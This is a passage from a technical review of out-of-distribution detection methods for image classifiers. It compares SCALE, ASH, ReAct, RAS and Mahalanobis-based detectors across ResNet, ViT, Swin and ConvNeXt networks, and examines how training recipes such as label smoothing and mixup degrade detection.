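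Xu and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption with a chi-square test and got average p-values from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet. They took values above 0.05 as support for the assumption, but this support is weak because failing to reject an assumption doesn't confirm it.

Guglielmo and Masana tested the inequality itself on the four main OpenOOD set-ups, all of which use a ResNet with a final ReLU. The inequality failed in three of them. According to the theory, scaling should hurt detection in those three and pruning should help, at least over a broad range of percentiles.

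The measured results fit this only partly. On CIFAR-10, SCALE raised FPR95 from 48.24% with plain energy to 71.77%, while ASH-P raised it only to 52.55%. But SCALE beat both plain energy and ASH-P in the other three set-ups. The inequality holds in only one set-up, so it must fail in at least two of the three where scaling worked better than pruning.

The theory's claim about pruning is also in doubt. Xu and colleagues reported that pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC on ResNet-50, but Guglielmo and Masana found that ASH-P raised it slightly, from 84.03% to 85.44%. It is well established that SCALE works on ResNet-50, but why it works is less certain. None of the discrepancies on these ReLU networks is nearly as large as the collapse of ASH-S on ViT-B/16.

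### How layer normalisation removes the signal

If $n_i$ stands for the normalised values before gain and bias, which sum to zero, the features after layer normalisation are $z_i = g_i n_i + \beta_i$. Their sum is therefore

$$Q = \sum_i g_i n_i + \sum_i \beta_i = \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)\, n_i + \sum_i \beta_i,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gain. If all gains were equal, the first term would vanish and $Q$ would be the same number for every image. With unequal gains it varies, but only through the differences between them. The same formula holds for Swin and MLP-Mixer.

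On ResNet-50, $Q$ measures the total activity of the features, and $r$ measures how evenly that activity is spread. Layer normalisation removes most of the variation in total activity. In the Gaussian model, it sets $\mu$ to zero for both ID and OOD images, and because no ReLU follows, $Q$ and $r$ are also zero for both. Real networks differ from this only because of the gains and biases.

*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) plotted $r$ for ImageNet images and five OOD datasets. On ResNet-50, $r$ was clearly higher for ID images. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, it did not separate the two groups and in some cases was higher for OOD images.

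### The same failure without attention

Guglielmo and Masana ran the same detectors on two sizes of ConvNeXt, which has negative features but no attention. The results are for OpenOOD's image sets, with each detector at its best setting. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50.46 / 84.03 | 83.03 / 69.36 | 93.29 / 59.36 | 88.48 / 72.35 |
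| ReAct | 42.46 / 87.15 | 69.45 / 77.87 | 64.06 / 80.85 | 66.15 / 79.12 |
| SCALE | 34.02 / 90.42 | 84.32 / 60.10 | 76.53 / 65.22 | 89.52 / 68.64 |
| ASH-P | 46.04 / 85.44 | 99.26 / 31.68 | 99.80 / 16.89 | 98.74 / 22.32 |
| ASH-S | 35.05 / 89.68 | 97.64 / 32.59 | 99.67 / 26.86 | 98.71 / 22.68 |

ASH-S accepted nearly every OOD image on both ConvNeXts, as it did on the Vision Transformer. ASH-S can therefore fail on networks without attention.

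The evidence is firmer for ConvNeXt-B than for ConvNeXt-T. Kim and colleagues obtained almost the same AUROC for ASH-S on ConvNeXt-B, 26.60%. For ConvNeXt-T, Guglielmo and Masana's supplementary results include a method listed only as "ASH", with an FPR95 of 78.59% and an AUROC of 70.86%, which match none of the three variants in their main results.

ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in more than the sign of its features, including its training recipe, so the comparison shows that attention isn't necessary for the failure but doesn't prove that negative features cause it. Results on other networks suggest that the drop in performance varies in size. EfficientNet is a convolutional network whose SiLU activation function outputs negative values, but none below about −0.28. On EfficientNet-B0, Guglielmo and Masana found that ASH-S lowered AUROC from 76.76% with plain energy to 56.18%, which is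 still above the 50% expected by chance.

DeiT3-B, a Vision Transformer trained with a different recipe, also has negative features. Kim and colleagues found that SCALE outperformed energy on this model, with an AUROC of 80.49% against 77.71%, while ASH-S had 52.26%. Negative features evidently make the failure possible but don't determine its severity.

### What pruning removes

SCALE uses the faulty ratio but prunes nothing. Its AUROC was only about 4 percentage points below plain energy's on ViT-B/16, and was higher than energy's on ConvNeXt-B. ASH-P prunes but doesn't use the ratio, and its ranking was inverted on all three networks with negative features. So pruning is the main cause of ASH-S's collapse.

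Pruning is harmful because a negative feature can be evidence for a class. When the class also has a negative weight for that feature, the product is positive and raises the logit. Kim and colleagues write the maximum logit, excluding the bias, as $C_p - C_n$, where $C_p$ is the total contribution of features whose sign matches that of their weight, and $C_n$ is the total size of the contributions from features whose sign doesn't match.

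Suppose that a network assigns an ID image and an OOD image to the same class. All numbers here are invented.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for the class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features, ID image | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Features, OOD image | 5 | 3 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The ID image has a logit of 5.9, and almost half of this comes from its negative features. Keeping only the top two features reduces the logit to 3.0. The OOD image starts lower, at 4.5, but its top two features supply 4.0 of that, so it loses only 0.5 and ends up ahead. The other detectors change the same two logits as follows:

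| Detector | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| ReAct with a ceiling of 3 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| SCALE, keeping the top two for the ratio | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| ASH-P, keeping the top two | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| ASH-S, keeping the top two | 2.5 | 4.0 |

SCALE narrows the gap between the two images' scores because its multiplier is 0.85 for the ID image and 1 for the OOD image, whose features sum to zero. ASH-P scores the OOD image above the ID image, and ASH-S does so by a wider margin.

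Kim and colleagues found that, in real networks, OOD images had more extreme feature values than ID images, both above and below zero. Sign-mismatched contributions, measured by $C_n/(C_p + C_n)$, also tended to make up a larger share for OOD images. The OOD vector in the example has both properties, and its sign-mismatched share is 17%, compared with 3% for the ID image.

On ResNet-50, pruning the lowest features raises the top class's logit, and raises it more for ID images. These features are zero or slightly positive, and the top class's weights for them are often negative, especially for ID images. In ConvNeXt and ViT, the lowest features are negative. If their weights are also often negative, these features tend to raise the logit, and pruning them lowers it.

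This would explain the inverted rankings, but no source has established it. Guglielmo and Masana report AUROCs far below 50% without explaining them, and the analysis by Kim and colleagues concerns scaling. Neither paper reports how much of the logit is lost to pruning for ID and OOD images on these networks, which would test the explanation directly. Any explanation also has to account for why ASH-S didn't invert the ranking on the ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which ends with the same layer normalisation.

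ASH-P's scores on ConvNeXt-B are inverted but still informative, as ASH-S's are on ViT-B/16. Reversing ASH-P's ranking would give an AUROC of 83.11%, much better than energy's 59.36%.

ReAct avoids both problems because it uses no ratio and changes only values above its ceiling, which leaves the negative features unchanged. It also caps the unusually high values that OOD images still produce on these networks. In the example, it lowers the OOD logit by 1.0 and the ID logit by 0.5. Guglielmo and Masana found that ReAct did better than energy on all six of their ImageNet networks, but they tuned its ceiling using OOD images. An untuned ceiling may not help, since ReAct failed to lower FPR95 on ViT-B/16 in earlier tests.

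### Repairing the ratio

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the ratio. A better test is to change the ratio and leave the network, its weights and the images as they are. Kim and colleagues did this by replacing every feature with its absolute value when calculating $r$:

$$r_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\sum_{i:\; |z_i| > P_{p,\text{abs}}} |z_i|},$$

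where $P_{p,\text{abs}}$ is the $p$-th percentile of the absolute values. The new ratio is always at least 1, and on ResNet-50 it is identical to the old one. In the invented example it is 15/7 = 2.14 for the ID image and 18/9 = 2 for the OOD image, so the multiplier is larger for the ID image again, at 8.5 against 7.4.

They also tried an earlier remedy, which sets negative features to zero when calculating the ratio. Logit scaling, which multiplies the logits instead of the features, calculates the ratio this way. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD's image sets.

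| Network | Energy | SCALE | SCALE, negatives zeroed in ratio | SCALE, absolute values in ratio | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.05 | 68.31 | 78.73 | 81.59 | 80.62 |
| Swin-B | 64.20 | 63.58 | 76.06 | 77.51 | 79.33 |
| SwinV2-B | 72.82 | 51.24 | 76.72 | 81.05 | 81.75 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.63 | 64.32 | 79.62 | 81.45 | 80.33 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.60 | 50.79 | 67.30 | 80.89 | 79.47 |
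| DeiT3-B | 77.71 | 80.49 | 80.19 | 80.49 | 83.01 |
| BEiTv2-B | 78.72 | 66.84 | 75.38 | 81.17 | 83.81 |

Changing only the ratio raised SCALE's AUROC by 13 to 30 points on six of the seven networks. This is strong evidence that cancellation between positive and negative values had been lowering SCALE's performance. The exception is DeiT3-B, where the original ratio already worked. With absolute values, $r$ seemed to separate ID from OOD images less well on that network, but AUROC stayed the same.

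Taking absolute values worked better than zeroing on every network, which suggests that the size of negative features is informative too. Still, the repaired SCALE beat softmax on only three of the seven networks, and by less than 2 points each time. Fixing the ratio therefore doesn't give these networks the 9-point gain over softmax that SCALE achieves on ResNet-50.

Kim and colleagues improved detection further by lowering the multiplier for images with many sign-mismatched contributions. They subtracted $\lambda\, C_n/(C_p + C_n)$ from $r_{\text{abs}}$, where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the correction. This raised AUROC from 77.51% to 83.29% on Swin-B and from 81.59% to 82.92% on ViT-B/16, but only from 90.24% to 90.65% on ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis detector still scored higher on ViT-B/16, at 86.77%.

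(FPR95 is not safely comparable between these two papers. For plain energy on ViT-B/16, their AUROCs differ by 0.3 points, but Kim and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70.83% and Guglielmo and Masana 88.48%.)

### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana took a different approach and gave up the ratio altogether. Their method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), gives every image the same set of feature values. It has a preparation stage and then a few steps for each new image:

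1. Sort the features of each training image from highest to lowest.
2. Average the sorted lists, rank by rank. This gives a reference profile containing the average highest value, the average second-highest value, and so on.
3. For a new image, replace its highest feature with the highest value in the profile, its second-highest feature with the second-highest value, and so on down to the lowest.
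4. Pass the altered vector to the final linear layer and compute the energy score.

If the profile is (3, 1, −1, −2), the features (−4, 5, 0, −1) become (−2, 3, 1, −1). Each feature keeps its rank but takes the profile's value for that rank. The sum, the Euclidean length and the ratio $r$ are now the same for all images, so they can't distort the detector's score. Scores differ between images only because their features rank in a different order.

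The invented pair of images shows how this can help. If the profile is the ID image's own sorted values, that image's logit stays at 5.9. The OOD image becomes (4, 2, −3, 1, −1, −1, −1, −2), and its logit falls from 4.5 to 3.7. It loses its extreme values but keeps its mismatched signs, which keep the logit low.

RAS has no percentile or ceiling to tune, but it needs ID images to build the profile. A few are enough to improve on the plain energy score, and they need not be labelled or come from the training set. The substitution hardly affects classification. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.17% to 76.04% on ResNet-50 and stayed at 81.14% on ViT-B/16.

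Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with ReAct, DICE, the three versions of ASH and SCALE in eight combinations of dataset and network. RAS had the lowest FPR95 in seven of them and the highest AUROC in five, although the competing methods were tuned. The gains were largest on ConvNeXt-B, where RAS had an FPR95 of 45.29%, compared with 64.06% for ReAct and 93.29% for energy. The exception on FPR95 was ResNet-50 with ImageNet, where RAS had 40.92% and SCALE 34.02%. RAS did worse there because $r$ carries useful information on that network, and RAS erases it by making $r$ equal for all images.

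To find out which changes matter, the two researchers tested a version that only lowers features above the profile and another that only raises features below it. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, lowering alone added 2.01 points to energy's AUROC, raising alone added 2.17, and the full method added 2.86. The gap between the average energy scores of ID and OOD images shrank slightly, from 4.85 to 4.39, but detection improved because the scores became less scattered. The standard deviation for ID images fell from 4.38 to 3.12. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone added 1.53 points and the full method only 0.20, so doing both isn't always best. The experiment covered only ResNets, so it doesn't establish why RAS works on networks with negative features.

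On the two transformers, RAS also falls short of detectors that leave the features as they are. These are Guglielmo and Masana's results on OpenOOD's image sets, with FPR95 first and AUROC second:

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 88.48 / 72.35 | 78.68 / 78.08 |
| Softmax | 63.75 / 81.03 | 57.92 / 82.48 |
| RAS | 55.19 / 81.48 | 49.71 / 82.33 |
| GEN | 47.65 / 85.33 | 45.00 / 86.17 |
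| Mahalanobis | 44.43 / 87.18 | 45.38 / 84.96 |

RAS accepts fewer OOD images than softmax at the 95% threshold, but its AUROC is about the same. GEN, which needs only the softmax probabilities, beats RAS on both networks and both measures. On ViT-B/16, RAS's worst near-OOD result is on SSB-hard, where its AUROC is 64.93%, compared with 68.94% for softmax. RAS prevents the collapse caused by pruning and scaling, but the results of GEN and the Mahalanobis detector show that these networks contain more information about OOD images than RAS recovers.

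## One architecture trained with two recipes

ResNet-50 differs from ViT-B/16 and Swin-T in both its layers and its training. PyTorch's model library, torchvision, makes it possible to separate the two because it includes two sets of ResNet-50 weights trained with different recipes. The layers are the same in both, including the final ReLU.

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) tests the same detectors on both sets of weights. The newer weights classify ImageNet more accurately (80.92% against 76.18%), but most of the detectors do much worse on them. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, as percentages. Each figure is the mean of OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD averages.

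| Detector | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.57 / 80.63 | 77.25 / 77.01 |
| Maximum logit | 53.02 / 83.02 | 84.75 / 72.84 |
| ASH | 49.62 / 83.97 | 90.59 / 53.53 |
| NNGuide | 44.81 / 86.68 | 72.07 / 65.77 |
| Nearest neighbour | 52.50 / 80.64 | 55.09 / 79.91 |

ASH accepted nine out of ten OOD images as ID on a convolutional network with no negative features. The performance of the nearest-neighbour detector, which doesn't use the logits, hardly changed, so the features still separate ID from OOD images about as well as before. NNGuide, which multiplies an energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images, performed much worse.

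Even the logits keep most of their information with the newer weights. Xiong and colleagues report that GEN, which uses only the softmax probabilities, had an AUROC of 83.31% with the older weights and 82.46% with the newer ones. The plain energy score's AUROC fell from 82.68% to 52.88%. ASH also relies on the energy score, which probably explains its failure on this network, whereas on ViT-B/16 the pruning itself caused most of the drop.

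Other convolutional networks with two sets of weights show the same pattern. With maximum logit, FPR95 on the far-OOD sets rose from 41.22% to 91.84% on a Wide ResNet-50 and from 45.16% to 91.49% on a RegNet. The increase on MobileNetV2 was smaller, from 38.54% to 62.88%.

### Which part of the recipe does the damage

PyTorch's *Image classification reference training scripts* list 90 epochs for the older ResNet-50 recipe. The newer one, published in PyTorch's *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives*, runs for 600 epochs and adds several techniques:

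- Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation, such as a change in brightness. Neither alters the label.
- Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 90% and spreads the rest over all classes.
- Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area.
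- Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training. The recipe also stops applying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the normalisation layers.

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on the 200-class subset of ImageNet. They added one change at a time to the older recipe and averaged three runs of each version. The table gives FPR95, again as the mean of the near and far averages.

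| Change to the older recipe | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 44.7 |
| Random erasing | 47.5 | 46.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| Longer training | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| Weight-decay change | 45.5 | 48.2 |
| Weight averaging | 43.4 | 45.4 |
| Label smoothing | 57.8 | 45.0 |
| Mixup | 49.0 | 45.9 |
| CutMix | 64.0 | 48.5 |
| All of them | 69.4 | 45.3 |

Only the techniques that change the labels hurt detection with the maximum logit. Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm to label smoothing and mixup, but their main text uses "mixup" to mean mixup and CutMix together. When the two were tested separately, CutMix raised FPR95 by 17 points and mixup by only 2.

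Part of that difference comes from the settings. The recipe draws mixup's blending proportion from a distribution that mostly gives almost pure images, but draws CutMix's from a uniform distribution. When Xiong and colleagues gave mixup the same distribution as CutMix, its AUROC fell from 86.48% to 84.70%, still above CutMix's 82.45%. Changing the strength of label smoothing had little effect, with an AUROC of 84.00% at the usual strength of 0.1 and 84.72% at 0.5.

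Two techniques that change the labels, label smoothing and mixup, also made near-OOD detection worse on CIFAR-10. One raised FPR95 from 61% to 94% and the other raised it to 76%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which. TrivialAugment cut it to 32%, so heavy augmentation is not a problem in itself.

### Why a smaller top logit can hurt detection

Xiong and colleagues explain the damage with two propositions. The first is that label smoothing and mixup hold down the top logit during training. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. The next training step raises the logit if this gradient is negative and lowers it if the gradient is positive.

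Suppose that a network with 200 classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. The ordinary target is 1, so the gradient is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and the step raises the logit. Label smoothing of strength $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the target to 0.9 + 0.1/200 = 0.9005. The gradient becomes +0.0495, and the step lowers the logit instead. In general, smoothing with $C$ classes adds

$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

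to the gradient of the correct class, which is 0.0995 here.

Without label smoothing, training keeps pushing the top logit up because the softmax probability never quite reaches 1. With smoothing, if the 199 wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, the network meets its target when the top logit exceeds the others by log(0.9005/0.0005), or about 7.5. Training penalises any larger gap.

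Mixup and CutMix work similarly, since an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of only 0.7 for its main class. The formal argument for mixup is weaker, though. It relies on an approximation of the loss, under which mixup changes the top logit's gradient by

$$\sum_{k \neq *} p_k \left(1 + p_* \log \frac{p_k}{p_*}\right),$$

where $p_*$ is the probability of the top class and $p_k$ that of another class. Xiong and colleagues state that this is never negative. But if the top class has a probability of 0.9 and 100 other classes have 0.001 each, it comes to about −0.51. The measurements are better evidence. On the 200-class subset, label smoothing and mixup both lowered the maximum logit, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly affected it.

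Lower logits need not harm detection. Subtracting 5 from every image's score, for instance, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. The second proposition is that detection suffers if ID scores fall by a larger fraction than OOD scores. Let $s_i$ and $s_o$ be the maximum logits of an ID and an OOD image under the old recipe, and let $r_i$ and $r_o$ be the fractions by which the new recipe reduces them. The ID image still scores at least as high as the OOD image if

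$$(1 - r_i)\, s_i \ge (1 - r_o)\, s_o, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1 - r_i}{1 - r_o}\, s_i \ge s_o.$$

If $r_i$ is larger than $r_o$, the fraction on the left of the second inequality is below 1. The new recipe then has the same effect on the ranking as shrinking only the ID scores. If the ID scores are positive, this can only turn correctly ordered pairs into wrongly ordered ones.

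Suppose three ID images score 20, 15 and 12, and three OOD images score 14, 11 and 8. The ID image scores higher in eight of the nine ID-OOD pairs, so AUROC is 89%. If the ID scores fall by 40% and the OOD scores by 25%, they become 12, 9 and 7.2 for ID and 10.5, 8.25 and 6 for OOD. The ID image now scores higher in only six pairs, and AUROC is 67%. If both groups had fallen by 40%, AUROC would have stayed at 89%.

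Xiong and colleagues measured the maximum logit and found that label smoothing and mixup both lowered it by a larger fraction for ID images than for OOD images. Neither proposition explains why. One plausible reason is that training directly changes the logits of images like those in the training set and affects those of OOD images only indirectly.

### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

A much larger experiment supports the main result. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes and tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each. Their eight OOD sets were OpenOOD's five, two of very simple images (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and one of synthetic test images. They retuned the detectors for each network, so settings chosen for the original ResNet-50 don't explain the losses.

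Detection tended to improve with classification accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks below that level had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and lowers accuracy. Among networks at or above the original's accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Over all 56 networks it was 0.04, so accuracy barely predicts how well a ResNet-50 supports detection.

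The individual recipes are more informative than the correlations. These are averages over all detectors and OOD sets, from Krumpl and colleagues:

| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 42.05 | 89.07 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 40.22 | 89.54 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 40.78 | 89.72 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 52.89 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 58.89 | 79.65 |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.92 | 62.90 | 74.33 |

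AutoAugment and AugMix alter images but don't change their labels. ResNet-50 trained with either was about as accurate as with mixup, but its average FPR95 was 12 points lower. This agrees with the experiments on the 200-class subset and shows that raising accuracy doesn't have to make detection worse.

Detectors based on distances or feature statistics degraded least. Besides the nearest-neighbour detector, Krumpl and colleagues single out RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, and GRAM, which compares correlations between channels at several network depths. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.74 points lower than on the original ResNet-50. Detectors that shape activations degraded much more. ReAct's FPR95 rose from 16.75% on the original network to 40.46% with mixup, 58.51% with CutMix and 88.55% with the newer torchvision recipe.

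SCALE still had the best average rank of all 21 detectors, but an average rank depends on the mix of networks, and only ten of the 56 came from what Krumpl and colleagues call improved training recipes. SCALE did very well on networks close to the original and could be mediocre elsewhere. In an analysis of variance, the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 7% for the choice of detector alone.

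Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet-1k only. These were more accurate than many of the ResNets but no better at detection. Again, the nearest-neighbour detector, RMDS and GRAM held up fairly well, while activation shaping degraded badly. The results can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training, because there were only four networks and their recipes are not among the 56 used for ResNet-50.

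### How PyTorch trained its transformers

The ViT and Swin checkpoints in torchvision had the same kind of training as the newer ResNet-50. PyTorch's training scripts record these settings:

| Network | Epochs | Label smoothing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older | 90 | None | None | None |
| ResNet-50, newer | 600 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| ViT-B/16 | 300 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Swin-T, Swin-S, Swin-B | 300 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
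| ConvNeXt, all sizes | 600 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

PyTorch's documentation is consistent with this. Its *vit_b_16* page describes the default weights as trained from scratch with a modified version of the recipe for DeiT, an earlier Vision Transformer, and its *swin_t* page describes a recipe similar to that of the original Swin paper. Xiong and colleagues label these checkpoints "v2", but for ViT-B/16 the label can only refer to the style of training, because PyTorch tags the weights as version 1 and offers no ViT-B/16 trained with the older, plainer recipe.

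Researchers often compare these checkpoints with the older ResNet-50. In the results of Xiong and colleagues, energy has an average FPR95 over OpenOOD's five sets of 88.5% on ViT-B/16 and 78.7% on Swin-T. Guglielmo and Masana reported 88.48% and 78.68%, so they almost certainly used the same weights. Their ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 76.17%, had the older weights. The training recipe in their comparison therefore differed along with the architecture, since the ResNet-50 was trained without label smoothing, mixup or CutMix and the two transformers were trained with all three.

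### Retraining only the final layer

If the damage is mostly in the logits, a new final layer should undo much of it. Xiong and colleagues tested this with their method, AugDelete. They pass the training images through the frozen network once, store the penultimate features, and train only the final weights $W$ and biases $b$ on them, using ordinary labels. A tenth of the training images gives most of the benefit.

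The table gives FPR95, averaged as before.

| Network | Final layer | Softmax | Maximum logit | ASH | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older | Original | 58.57 | 53.02 | 49.62 | 52.50 |
| ResNet-50, newer | Original | 77.25 | 84.75 | 90.59 | 55.09 |
| ResNet-50, newer | Retrained | 60.45 | 63.11 | 65.11 | 55.09 |
| Swin-T | Original | 60.11 | 74.29 | 84.27 | 52.94 |
| Swin-T | Retrained | 53.88 | 53.43 | 61.32 | 52.94 |
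| ViT-B/16 | Original | 66.77 | 85.74 | 89.52 | 51.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | Retrained | 52.49 | 50.08 | 49.98 | 51.20 |

On ViT-B/16, a new final layer lowered FPR95 by 36 points for maximum logit and by 40 points for ASH, while accuracy barely fell, from 81.14% to 81.00%. Accuracy fell from 81.59% to 81.30% on Swin-T and from 80.92% to 80.31% on ResNet-50.

AugDelete can't repair the features, so the nearest-neighbour results are the same before and after. NNGuide on the newer ResNet-50 improved only from 72.07% to 58.22%, compared with 44.81% on the older weights. Maximum logit regained the AUROC it had on the older weights (83.08% against 83.02%), but its FPR95 remained 10 points higher. Retraining the whole network for the same 15 epochs lowered far-OOD FPR95 on ResNet-50 from 56.18% to 45.45% but raised it on Swin-T from 37.79% to 51.26%.

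Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise for people who can train from scratch. It drops label smoothing, keeps the augmentations that don't change labels, and adds a loss term that makes logits higher for ordinary images than for mixed ones. It then retrains the final layer as in AugDelete. A ResNet-50 trained this way for 100 epochs reached 77.70% accuracy and an FPR95 of 49.06% with maximum logit, both better than with the older weights.

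### How much of the gap the recipe could explain

For maximum logit, the recipe could explain the whole gap. ViT-B/16's FPR95 is 33 points higher than that of the older ResNet-50, but only 1 point higher than that of the newer one, whose recipe is much closer to its own. Swin-T's FPR95 is 10 points lower than the newer ResNet-50's. With a new final layer, ViT-B/16 does slightly better than the older ResNet-50 with its original final layer. Giving the older ResNet-50 a new final layer too would probably change little, because on the 200-class subset, AugDelete only moved the FPR95 of a ResNet-18 trained with the older recipe from 46.9% to 47.5%.

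The recipes for ViT-B/16 and the newer ResNet-50 differ in optimiser, training length and augmentation, so this is still not a controlled comparison of architectures. A cleaner test would be to train a ViT-B/16 with and without the label-changing techniques and keep everything else the same, as Xiong and colleagues did with ResNet-18.

The case of ASH is less clear because Xiong and colleagues don't say which version they used. Its AUROC on the original ViT-B/16 was 65.45%, far from the inverted rankings that Guglielmo and Masana found for ASH-P and ASH-S on what appear to be the same weights. A new final layer might not be enough to make those two versions work. The training recipe also can't explain the improvement that Kim and colleagues achieved by changing only the ratio in SCALE, because they didn't change the trained weights.

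The training recipe complicates the evidence from ConvNeXt. Like ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt has negative features, and ASH-P and ASH-S fail on it. But if its weights came from torchvision, both networks were also trained with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. The newer ResNet-50 was trained with all three and has no negative features. ASH did no worse on it than plain energy, and its AUROC stayed just above 50%, so the recipe alone was not enough to invert that version's ranking.

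It is also unclear how far these results apply to the eight classifiers that Zhao and colleagues tested. PyTorch's scripts include no MLP-Mixer, so at least the two Mixers probably came from elsewhere and were trained with other recipes. Many published Vision Transformers also had large-scale pretraining, whose effect these experiments on ImageNet-1k cannot measure.

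## Feature norms and the Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis detector uses only the penultimate features, which it neither prunes nor scales, so retraining the final layer can't help it. It beat every feature-shaping method on ViT-B/16 in Guglielmo and Masana's comparison. It does badly on some other transformers, including some that classify ImageNet more accurately than that ViT. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of this variation to the length of the feature vectors.

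### The score and its two assumptions

The detector first computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class. It then pools the deviations of all $N$ training images from their own class averages into one covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{i:\; y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^{\top},$$

where $y_i$ is the class of training image $i$. For a new image with features $z$, the squared distance to class $c$ and the final score are

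$$d_c(z) = (z - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c), \qquad s(z) = -\min_c d_c(z).$$

If the features are uncorrelated, the inverse matrix divides each squared deviation by the variance of that feature, with no parameter to tune. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 9.

The score rests on the assumptions that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix, differing only in their means. If both assumptions hold, the log-density of $z$ under class $c$ is $-d_c(z)/2$ plus a constant shared by all classes, so the score ranks images by how typical they are of the nearest class. If the classes have different covariances, the detector overstates distances for widely spread classes and rejects too many of their images. It also understates distances for compact classes and accepts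 too many out-of-distribution images near them.

### How SwinV2 departs from the model

Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis detector on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using NINCO, a dataset whose makers removed images showing ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B, a later version of Swin, had an FPR95 of 58.2% and an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1%. A ViT-B/16 had a lower FPR95 of 31.3%, although its accuracy was also lower, at 84.5%. The ViT was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation.

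Feature norms are a simple test of the Gaussian assumption, because vectors drawn from a Gaussian with many dimensions tend to have nearly the same length. If SwinV2-B's 1,024 features were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the norm would average about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7. In general, the squared norm for class $c$ should stay close to $\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$ plus the sum of the variances in $\Sigma$.

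When Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, the norms varied little, as expected under the Gaussian model. The norms of the real training features varied far more, both between and within classes. On the augreg ViT, the norms of the real features were roughly as expected under the Gaussian model. Deviations from the class averages along single directions also had heavier tails than a Gaussian on SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B/16, but not on the augreg ViT.

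To test the shared covariance, Müller and Hein measured how far each class's own covariance $\Sigma_c$ departs from $\Sigma$. Their variance-deviation score for one class is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^{\top} A_c\, u)^2\right] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{D(D+2)}, \qquad A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where $D$ is the number of features, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $u$ is a random direction. In words, rescale the feature space so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, pick a direction at random, and square the difference between the class's variance and 1. The score is the average over all directions, and the figure for a network is the average over all classes. A class whose variance was 1.5 times the shared value in every direction would score 0.25.

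SwinV2-B scored 0.26, DeiT3-B/16 0.24 and the augreg ViT 0.05. The square roots of these scores give how far class variances typically differ from the shared value, which is about 50% on SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B/16 and 22% on the ViT.

### Short vectors pass as in-distribution

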